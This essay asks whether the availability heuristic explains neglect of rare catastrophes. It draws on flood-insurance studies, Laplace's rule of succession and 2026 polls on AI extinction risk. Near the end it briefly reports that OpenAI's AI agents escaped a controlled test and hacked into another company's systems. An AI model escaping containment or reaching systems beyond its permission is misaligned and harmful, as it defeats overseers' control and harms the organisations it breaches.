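For his 1962 study, Robert Kates interviewed householders and business owners in LaFollette, Tennessee, where a creek had flooded in 1950, and in five other American towns. William Travis's *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates (1929-2018)* quotes the study's account of business owners who stocked sandbags after the flood, gradually got rid of the sand, and ended up "uncertain as to the location of the bags".

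Interviews cannot establish why some people expect more floods and others dismiss the danger. Most people in Aurora, Indiana, were certain of further floods, while those in Watkins Glen, New York, thought them unlikely. People who remember many floods may expect more because floods come easily to mind, or because a river that has often flooded is more likely to flood again. Some of the residents Kates describes denied that floods happened at all, although their neighbours remembered one, so they had an example available and did not use it.

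Burton, Kates and White's finding that flood damage can rise after people build levees has a similar weakness. Suppose a town floods every ten years and loses $1 million each time, or $100,000 a year on average. A levee then stops all but one flood in a hundred years, and people build so much behind it that this flood costs $20 million, or $200,000 a year on average. The new residents may correctly judge that a flood is now a tenth as likely, and overlook only how much they could lose.

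### Why homeowners had no insurance

By the early 1970s the US government was subsidising flood insurance, but few people bought it. When a flood devastated Rapid City, South Dakota, in June 1972, only 29 policies were in force there. Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues investigated why so few people bought insurance in *Limited Knowledge and Insurance Protection* (1977), the manuscript of a book published the following year. They interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood areas and 1,006 in earthquake areas of California, about half of them insured.

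Over 60 percent of the uninsured didn't know that the insurance was available for their own house. Nearly three quarters of the homeowners in flood areas had been unaware of any flood problem when they moved in, and sellers and estate agents had no incentive to mention it.

Price explains some of the refusals. Subsidised flood cover cost about $3 a year for each $1,000 insured. Among uninsured people who could name the most they would pay, 27 percent named a higher figure, so they would presumably have bought a policy if they had known the price. The others would not pay even $3, perhaps because they thought a flood unlikely or, in some cases, were short of money.

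The expectation of federal aid explains less about why people go without disaster insurance than economists had supposed. About three quarters of uninsured people who expected losses of $10,000 or less expected no aid, and even among those who expected larger losses, most expected none.

The homeowners also estimated the chance of a severe flood or earthquake damaging their home in the next year. In flood areas, uninsured people gave much lower estimates than insured people, and many put the chance at 1 in 100,000 or less. This is the survey's best evidence that people underrate disasters. But Kunreuther and colleagues pointed out that some people may have given a low figure to justify being uninsured. They also did not compare each person's estimate with the actual risk to their house, so they could not say how many of the low estimates were wrong.

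The researchers then compared each person's estimates with their decision about buying insurance. Someone who thinks a severe flood has a 1 in 100 chance each year should expect a policy to pay out about $10 a year for each $1,000 insured, so a $3 premium is a bargain. If they think the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected payout is only a cent. The table gives the results for the flood areas, excluding people whom a lender or agency had required to buy insurance.

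| On the homeowner's own estimates | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Expected no damage from a severe flood | 10% | 29% |
| Could not estimate the premium or the probability | 19% | 50% |
| Premium no higher than the expected payout | 42% | 9% |
| Premium up to ten times the expected payout | 9% | 3% |
| Premium over ten times the expected payout | 20% | 9% |

Half of the uninsured could not give a figure for the premium, the probability of a flood, or both, so the researchers could not tell whether those people's decisions matched their beliefs about the risk. Of the 21 percent who gave enough figures to check this, nearly half should have bought a policy by their own estimates. Another 29 percent expected no damage, which fits the idea that people underrate floods, but some of them may have lived on high ground.

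Experience of floods mattered when the damage was costly. In the flood sample, 48 percent of people with no past damage had insurance, compared with 83 percent of those who had lost more than $10,000. One man in Norristown, Pennsylvania, had two feet of water in his basement in 1971 and assumed the river would probably never rise higher. A flood the next year severely damaged his house. He had made the mistake Kates described, of treating a small flood as the worst possible.

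Small earthquakes also seem to have discouraged people from insuring. Only 38 percent of Californians with losses of up to $500 had earthquake insurance, compared with 46 percent of those with no losses. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested instead that people had learned that policies do not cover small losses. And Californians did not treat small earthquakes as the worst possible. Few had suffered serious damage, yet many expected a severe earthquake to cost them more than $10,000, which the researchers thought was too much because nearly all of them lived in wooden houses.

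The team also ran laboratory experiments in which people imagined drawing balls from urns and could insure against drawing one that meant a loss. The researchers stated the probabilities, so nobody had to estimate them from memory. At the same premium, people preferred insuring against likely small losses to insuring against unlikely large ones. They could therefore neglect a rare disaster without misjudging its probability, apparently because they ignored chances below some threshold. These experiments explain inaction, but they do not support the premise that people underestimate the probability of unprecedented disasters.

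### Buying insurance after a flood

If people rely on what comes to mind, they should buy more insurance just after a flood and let it lapse as the memory fades. Plainfield, New Jersey, flooded in early August 1973, and residents bought 220 of that year's 329 policies in August and September.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, looked for this pattern in about 27 million yearly US flood insurance policies from 1990 to 2007. The government sets premiums nationally and does not raise them for a house that has flooded, so price changes could not explain changes in demand. The number of policies per person was flat in the years before a flood, rose to 9 percent above its earlier level the year after, and then declined. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect a difference.

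This 9 percent is an increase over existing policies, so a town with 100 policies would then have 109. Most uninsured households stayed uninsured even after a flood that the president declared a disaster. Some of the buyers were also meeting a legal requirement, because a 1973 law made disaster victims buy insurance if they wanted federal money for rebuilding.

The law cannot explain why the number of flood insurance policies also rose in places that stayed dry. Between 1980 and 2007, it rose by 7.9 percent in flooded communities in the year of the flood. It also rose by 3.1 percent in communities that received the same local television stations but lay outside the disaster counties, and so did not qualify for the aid. Stations in areas with a major flood carried over three times as many stories about floods as stations elsewhere. People in dry communities responded just as much when the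 flooded place had a different flood history from their own, even though the flood was then weaker evidence about their own risk.

The television result is good evidence that vivid news affects what people do. It does not necessarily conflict with Pachur's finding that media coverage does not skew estimates of deaths, because Gallagher measured purchases and inferred beliefs from them. A news report might remind people to buy a policy they had been meaning to buy, without changing how likely they think a flood is.

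Gallagher considers availability consistent with his results, but he gives other explanations equal weight. Residents may forget old floods or wrongly think them irrelevant. Newcomers may know only about floods since they arrived, and on average 5.5 percent of a county's residents moved in each year. The increase faded faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, which fits the explanation about newcomers.

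Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found that a single large storm had a lasting effect on insurance in some places. In the official flood zone, the increase in insurance disappeared after three years. Just outside the zone, where many people had probably thought themselves safe, the increase was highly persistent. Fading memory cannot easily explain this difference between people who lived close together and went through the same storm. People outside the zone may have learned something new from the storm, while the flood map had already shown those inside that they were at risk.

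### How small samples hide rare events

Newcomers who know only the floods of their own time can underestimate the risk even if they remember those years perfectly. Suppose a river has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year and a woman has lived beside it for 20 years. The chance that she has seen no flood is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82 percent. If she has seen none and judges by the share of years with a flood, she will estimate the chance as zero.

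The errors would cancel out only on average, as with deaths counted among acquaintances. Of 1,000 people in separate towns who did the same, about 818 would put the chance at zero and the other 182 at 5 percent or more.

Psychologists call choices based on such samples "decisions from experience." In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared them with choices in which people read the odds. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points. Among students who read these odds, 64 percent accepted the certain loss. Others had to learn about the options by pressing two buttons as often as they liked before choosing, and each press showed a possible outcome. Only 28 percent of these students accepted the certain loss.

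The students who sampled typically pressed the buttons about 15 times. Someone who pressed the risky button seven times had a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss. In 2018, Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined over 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and confirmed that small samples were the largest cause of the difference, though a difference remained even when people's samples matched the true odds.

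This research shows that people can underweight rare events even when their memory is unbiased. Different towns flood at different times, so some people always have recent experience of a flood and may overestimate the risk. But no one alive has experienced human extinction, so no one has experience that could correct other people's judgments of that risk.

### What a clean record should teach

A person who has never seen an event does not have to conclude that it is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. Assume at the start that every probability p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After n trials without the event, the plausibility of each p is proportional to (1 − p) to the power n, and averaging p with these weights gives

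estimated probability = 1 / (n + 2)

After 20 years without a flood, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 22, or 4.5 percent, which is higher than the true 1 percent in the example. The estimate would fall below 1 percent only after 98 years. Someone who learns this way can reasonably have a low estimate, but an estimate of zero is a mistake.

Our species has avoided extinction for 300,000 years, so the rule gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 300,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 3,000 for the next century. A low estimate is therefore sound for dangers that have not changed.

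The rule assumes that the chance is the same in every trial, and a new technology may change it. If we start counting when the technology appears, ten years without disaster give a yearly chance of 1 in 12, but this figure comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption. The learning model that Gallagher used for floods generalizes Laplace's rule to allow other starting beliefs. Someone who began with an estimate of 1 in 100 per year, held as firmly as if it came from 100 years of records, would reach 1 in 110 after the same ten years. We therefore cannot tell from a short record whether a low estimate of a new danger is too low.

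### How likely people think extinction is

Many people give high estimates when researchers ask them directly about human extinction. In a web survey that Bruce Tonn published in 2009, 45 percent of almost 600 respondents believed that humans will become extinct. In 2015, Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley reported a survey of over 2,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. About a quarter put the chance that humans will be wiped out within a hundred years at 50 percent or more.

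Some of these people may have written 50 percent to mean that they had no idea. The wording of the question also affects the answer, as it did with the influenza estimates. In work that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, members of the public typically put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent. When the researchers instead asked for odds of 1 in some number, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the typical answer was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

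The institute also ran a forecasting tournament, in which the typical estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6 percent among specialists in the relevant risks and 1 percent among people with a record of accurate forecasts. Compared with these figures, the public's estimate of 5 percent is not low, but its estimate of 1 in 15 million is extremely low. Nobody knows the true figure, so surveys cannot support the premise that people underestimate the chance of extinction, though they refute the stronger claim that people give it a probability of zero.

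### Why people might do little anyway

People may also neglect extinction because they do not consider it much worse than other catastrophes. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the war that kills everyone would prevent all future generations from existing.

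Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this on members of the public and students in 2019, using a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people instead of Parfit's 99 percent. Most people thought that humanity should prevent extinction. Yet in the basic version, only about a quarter of the Americans agreed with Parfit that the difference between near-extinction and extinction is greater than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction. Nearly half agreed when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and about three quarters agreed when survival meant a very good future. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people ordinarily think about the immediate deaths and not about the lost future.

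These participants compared outcomes that the researchers had described, so the probability of extinction did not affect their answers. Their answers could explain why people give extinction no special priority, however likely it is.

Incentives could explain inaction even among people who judge the probability and the harm correctly. Preventing a global disaster has the usual problem of public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Suppose a prevention project costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country with 4 percent of the world's people gains only $4 billion, so it does better to let others pay. Future generations, who would gain most, cannot contribute.

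Flood insurance is different because the household that pays for it receives the payout. Homeowners who turned down a subsidised policy were not leaving the cost to others, and most did not expect the government to cover their losses, so psychology or ignorance is needed to help explain their choice. Their example doesn't show that psychology is the main reason governments neglect extinction, because governments also face the public-goods problem.

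Jonathan Wiener, an American law professor, combined several of these explanations in his 2016 article *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. He argued that people neglect rare catastrophes because no examples are available, because large numbers of deaths numb their feelings, and because the law cannot deter anyone from causing a disaster so large that no court would survive to punish them. The public often worries more than experts do about ordinary dangers, but Wiener expected experts to worry more about rare ones, because they can study a danger without having lived through it.

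Asteroids are a useful test because no historical record describes one destroying a civilisation. In 1998, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. The search cost only a few million dollars a year, so one country could pay for it even though the whole world benefited. Astronomers could also estimate how often such asteroids strike, and in 1994 people had watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. The lack of a human precedent did not prevent action in this case, but low cost, good statistics and the sight of a collision may each have helped.

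## Public judgments of AI risk

The writers of the 2000s wanted to explain why so few people worried about AI, but by 2026 most Americans said they did. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

That figure doesn't settle whether people neglect the risk. People can worry about a disaster they think is improbable, or think one is probable but care more about rent or health care. The argument from availability concerns only how probable people think the disaster is.

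### Worry, probability and priority

Public First, a London polling firm, asked 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September 2026 about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Seventeen percent thought this almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Public First also polled Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and over half of adults in each country saw at least a moderate risk, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

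The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June and reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In the poll, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent listed AI among their two top issues.

| Judgment | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% |
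| Probability | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (Politico) | 63% |
| Probability | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI (The Argument) | 27% |
| Priority | AI is one of my two top issues (The Argument) | 6% |

A quarter of the voters in the magazine's poll thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not list it as a top issue. About 2 percent must therefore have thought extinction likely and listed AI. AI was a top issue for about 7 percent of voters who thought it likely to end humanity and about 5 percent of everyone else. These shares are approximate because of rounding, but the two groups clearly gave AI much the same priority.

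Even among voters who said that extinction was likely, most did not treat it as a pressing issue. This fits poorly with the argument that people do little about AI because they underestimate the chance of disaster. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for the magazine, argued that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. That idea resembles availability, but it explains how much a danger matters to people, not how probable they think it is. Some voters may also have called extinction "likely" without giving it much thought. The poll came before that summer's AI news, so voters may rank AI higher now.

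### How wording changes the answers

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. That month, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults how much they worried about AI's negative effects, and estimated that 72 percent worried little or not at all.

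A larger share of people expressed concern about extinction in YouGov's survey than worry about AI's negative effects in general in Rethink Priorities' survey, even though extinction is only one of those effects. This is probably because the questions measured different things. YouGov's question measures whether people take the possibility of extinction seriously once they hear of it, which even someone who never thinks about AI can do. Rethink Priorities' question comes closer to measuring how much AI troubles them.

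Mentioning AI may not matter much either. When YouGov asked in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, 41 percent were concerned, about as many as had been concerned about AI the year before. The general question should produce a higher figure, since anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that some technology will. The polls were months apart, but the similar results suggest that part of the concern about AI is general unease about technology.

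People's answers to questions about probability depend on the period asked about and the options offered. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 percent of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. Politico's 63 percent includes people who chose "moderate risk", which could mean a 1 in 2 chance to one person and 1 in 100 to another. Even the public's numerical estimates of the chance of extinction shifted greatly with the answer format.

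In a spring 2026 poll of 1,099 citizens, 46 percent expected AI to affect society negatively, but only 28 percent expected it to affect their own lives negatively (YouGov, 2026).

Few people put AI ahead of other issues, but large majorities favour caution when pollsters ask about AI alone. In the same YouGov poll, 75 percent wanted more regulation of AI. In September, 86 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.

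### Whether concern followed events

YouGov repeated its question about the end of the human race in November 2023, in late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs) and twice in 2025 (YouGov, 2025). The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) extends the series to June 2026.

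| Year | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% |
| 2022 | – | 38% |
| 2023 | 46% in April, 43% in November | 52% |
| 2024 | 36% in late autumn | 51% |
| 2025 | 37% in March, 43% in June | 50% |
| 2026 | – | 52% in June |

Concern about AI rose before any AI catastrophe had happened. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nearly half of Americans were already concerned about extinction from AI in spring 2023. Availability may still have mattered, since in those months people could read many warnings and try the technology themselves.

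The ten-point fall in concern about extinction from April 2023 to late 2024 looks a little like people letting their flood insurance lapse after a flood. The April poll came just after a widely reported open letter calling for a pause in AI development. But nobody measured news coverage alongside these polls, and Pew's figure did not fall over the same period. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* warns that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare, which makes it easy to read too much into such patterns.

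Films about hostile machines cannot explain these changes in concern, which fell from 2023 to 2024 even though Americans knew much the same films in both years. The films could still help explain why so many people took the possibility seriously in the first place.

Pew's figure supports the stronger version of the availability argument, that people's estimates of an unprecedented danger barely change as the danger grows. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, but the share of people more concerned than excited varied by no more than two points. Other polls changed more. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, also without a disaster to prompt it.

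Events in the summer of 2026 came closer to being an example of AI risk. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10 percent.

Polls do not show the sharp rise in concern that would be expected if concern depends on examples. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent of Americans in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. At the end of September, the figure was 53 percent. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 36 percent in an August Reuters/Ipsos poll and 39 percent in a September one thought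 AI was having a negative effect on society. The three-point change is within the usual margin of error for a poll of 1,277 people, and the August poll was also taken after the hacking.

These questions are about everyday harm, though, and the events of the summer are more relevant to catastrophe. Quinnipiac's 73 percent was measured only once, so it can't show a rise. The best comparison over time is in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

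Liberals and conservatives had lived through the same incidents and could have seen the same films. The availability heuristic can explain the difference in their views of AI risk only if liberals saw more of the relevant news or remembered it better, and nobody has shown that they did. Political loyalty is at least as plausible an explanation, since President Trump backs fast development of AI. But the split depends on the question asked. In Politico's poll, 17 percent of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that views on AI don't closely follow partisanship.

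Warnings seem to have influenced people even without a disaster. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four British adults told the pollster Opinium in September that warnings about a threat to humanity had led them to use AI less or stop using it. Some may have been wrong about why they changed their behaviour, or reported a change they never made. Still, the result fits the suggestion that people judge unprecedented dangers partly by what they hear from people who seem knowledgeable.

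Pollsters have rarely asked what comes to mind when people think about AI, though the availability heuristic depends on this. One exception is a British poll from the week of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, when newspapers were full of warnings about human survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that 18 percent of Britons said they thought first of AI's risks to humanity's survival, while 50 percent thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs. The figures were essentially the same as in an earlier poll, so the headlines had not changed what people thought of first.

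Remembered examples alone also do not easily explain how people rank threats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55 percent, ahead of climate change (34 percent) and a pandemic (26 percent), although Americans had lived through a pandemic only five years earlier and most had never experienced a nuclear attack. Availability could still explain this ranking if films and the Cold War made nuclear war easy to picture, but having survived a pandemic is also a good reason to think that pandemics do not end the species.

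### Experiments with warnings

Surveys can't separate the effect of a story from everything else that happened in the same months. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tried to isolate that effect in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms.

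The availability heuristic predicts the increase in concern, since a headline about catastrophe gives readers a scenario they can later call to mind. But readers also learn from the headline that somebody considers the danger serious enough to report, which might raise concern even among those who could already imagine a catastrophe easily. The measured outcome was also concern, which can rise while a person's estimate of the probability stays the same.

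*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to separating vividness from argument. The researchers randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. One by the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised the fears of a respected expert, and one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a vivid scenario set in the near future. A third, by the technologist Bill Joy, warned mainly about technologies other than AI. The fourth, a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk, was the baseline.

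If vividness matters, Aschenbrenner's scenario should move readers more than Russell's summary. But the passages also differ in author, claims and age, so a difference between the groups would have several possible causes. AI experts have probably seen most of these arguments before, so one more passage may not make a catastrophe easier for them to imagine.

None of the surveys and experiments described here changes only how easily people can imagine an AI disaster, so none tests the availability explanation directly. Until researchers do that, availability is one of several explanations that fit what people say about AI.

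### Risks and benefits of AI

The affect argument of the 2000s assumed that people like AI, but only a minority of Americans now do. In June 2026, 9 percent of Americans told Pew that they were more excited than concerned about AI. In YouGov's spring poll, 31 percent expected AI to have positive effects on society and 46 percent expected negative ones. If people judge AI by their overall feeling about it, most Americans should now be exaggerating its risks and underrating its benefits.

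The affect heuristic may still explain neglect of AI risk among people who like AI. In June 2025, 51 percent of Americans who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to benefit society, compared with 26 percent of all Americans. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Experts might underrate the risks because they like the technology, or they might like it because they know more about it.

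In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked people in Germany about 71 statements on what AI might do, such as carry out medical diagnoses or determine warfare. Participants rated how likely each statement was to come true, how risky and how useful it would be, and how positively or negatively they felt about it. They rated criminal misuse as the greatest risk and medical diagnosis as the most useful application.

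Across the 71 statements, perceived risk correlated negatively with perceived benefit (−0.52), as has been found for older technologies. Overall evaluation correlated at −0.80 with perceived risk and 0.90 with perceived benefit. Respondents' ratings of how likely a statement was to come true were not reliably related to their ratings of its risk, so they did not treat probability and riskiness as the same thing.

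The three correlations allow a rough check on the affect account. If overall feeling were the only link between the risk and benefit ratings, the two should correlate at about −0.72 (−0.80 × 0.90). The actual correlation is weaker, so something else must push the ratings in the same direction. One possibility is that many respondents believe, as Yudkowsky assumed, that more powerful uses of AI are both more useful and more dangerous.

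It is also possible that people worked out their overall evaluation from the risks and benefits. According to a calculation from the published correlations, risk and benefit together account for about 96 percent of the variation in the average evaluations, with benefit counting about one and a half times as much as risk. Weighing risks against benefits would produce this pattern. However, because these are averages over many people, they make any such formula look more precise than one person's thinking is.

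*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared the public with academic AI experts, this time across individuals. Experts who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, so the inverse relation held among experts too. In one model of how much value people attributed to AI, perceived benefit counted about three times as much as perceived risk (0.62 against −0.20). Experts and the public traded risk against benefit slightly differently.

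The groups differed more in how they connected risk with likelihood. Experts who saw more risk in AI were not significantly more or less likely to expect the statements about it to come true. Members of the public who saw AI as risky were more likely to expect the statements to come true, and so were those who saw it as beneficial. A good or bad feeling about AI should not produce that combination, because it would push expectations in opposite directions for good and bad outcomes. It seems more likely that some people expect AI to have large effects, both good and bad.

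### Why forecasters disagree

The public may not have thought hard about AI, but forecasters who have done so still disagree widely about how dangerous it is. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views of the risk. The concerned group were specialists, and most of the sceptics had a record of accurate forecasts. The concerned group's typical estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.

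Participants in the project spent many hours reading and discussing each other's arguments, so the sceptics heard detailed accounts of how an AI catastrophe might come about. If the sceptics' estimates had been low because they could not picture such a catastrophe, these accounts should have raised those estimates. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best they found would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups on average. This suggests that the groups disagreed about many things rather than one fact that either side had overlooked.

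The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics typically gave a 30 percent chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Severe harm could mean extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, discussed this result in the 80,000 Hours interview *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The long-run question covers more outcomes than the question about 2100, so the answers are not strictly comparable. But a harmful AI future is equally unprecedented over either period. Sceptics who give it a 30 percent chance can evidently imagine it, and their low estimates for this century probably reflect a belief that AI will develop slowly or that people will have time to correct mistakes.

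The sceptics may still have treated the lack of precedent as evidence, starting from a low estimate because past technologies did not destroy humanity. But that is a deliberate argument, which the concerned group could dispute openly, and it doesn't depend on how easily anything comes to mind.

The study is a limited test of availability. It involved only 22 people, whom the researchers picked because they disagreed, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. Forecasters with good records may also have learned to distrust vivid stories, so hearing more of them might change little. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), uses forecasts from spring 2023. Repeating the exercise with the same people would show whether the real hacking incident in summer 2026 moved the sceptics more than hours of argument had.
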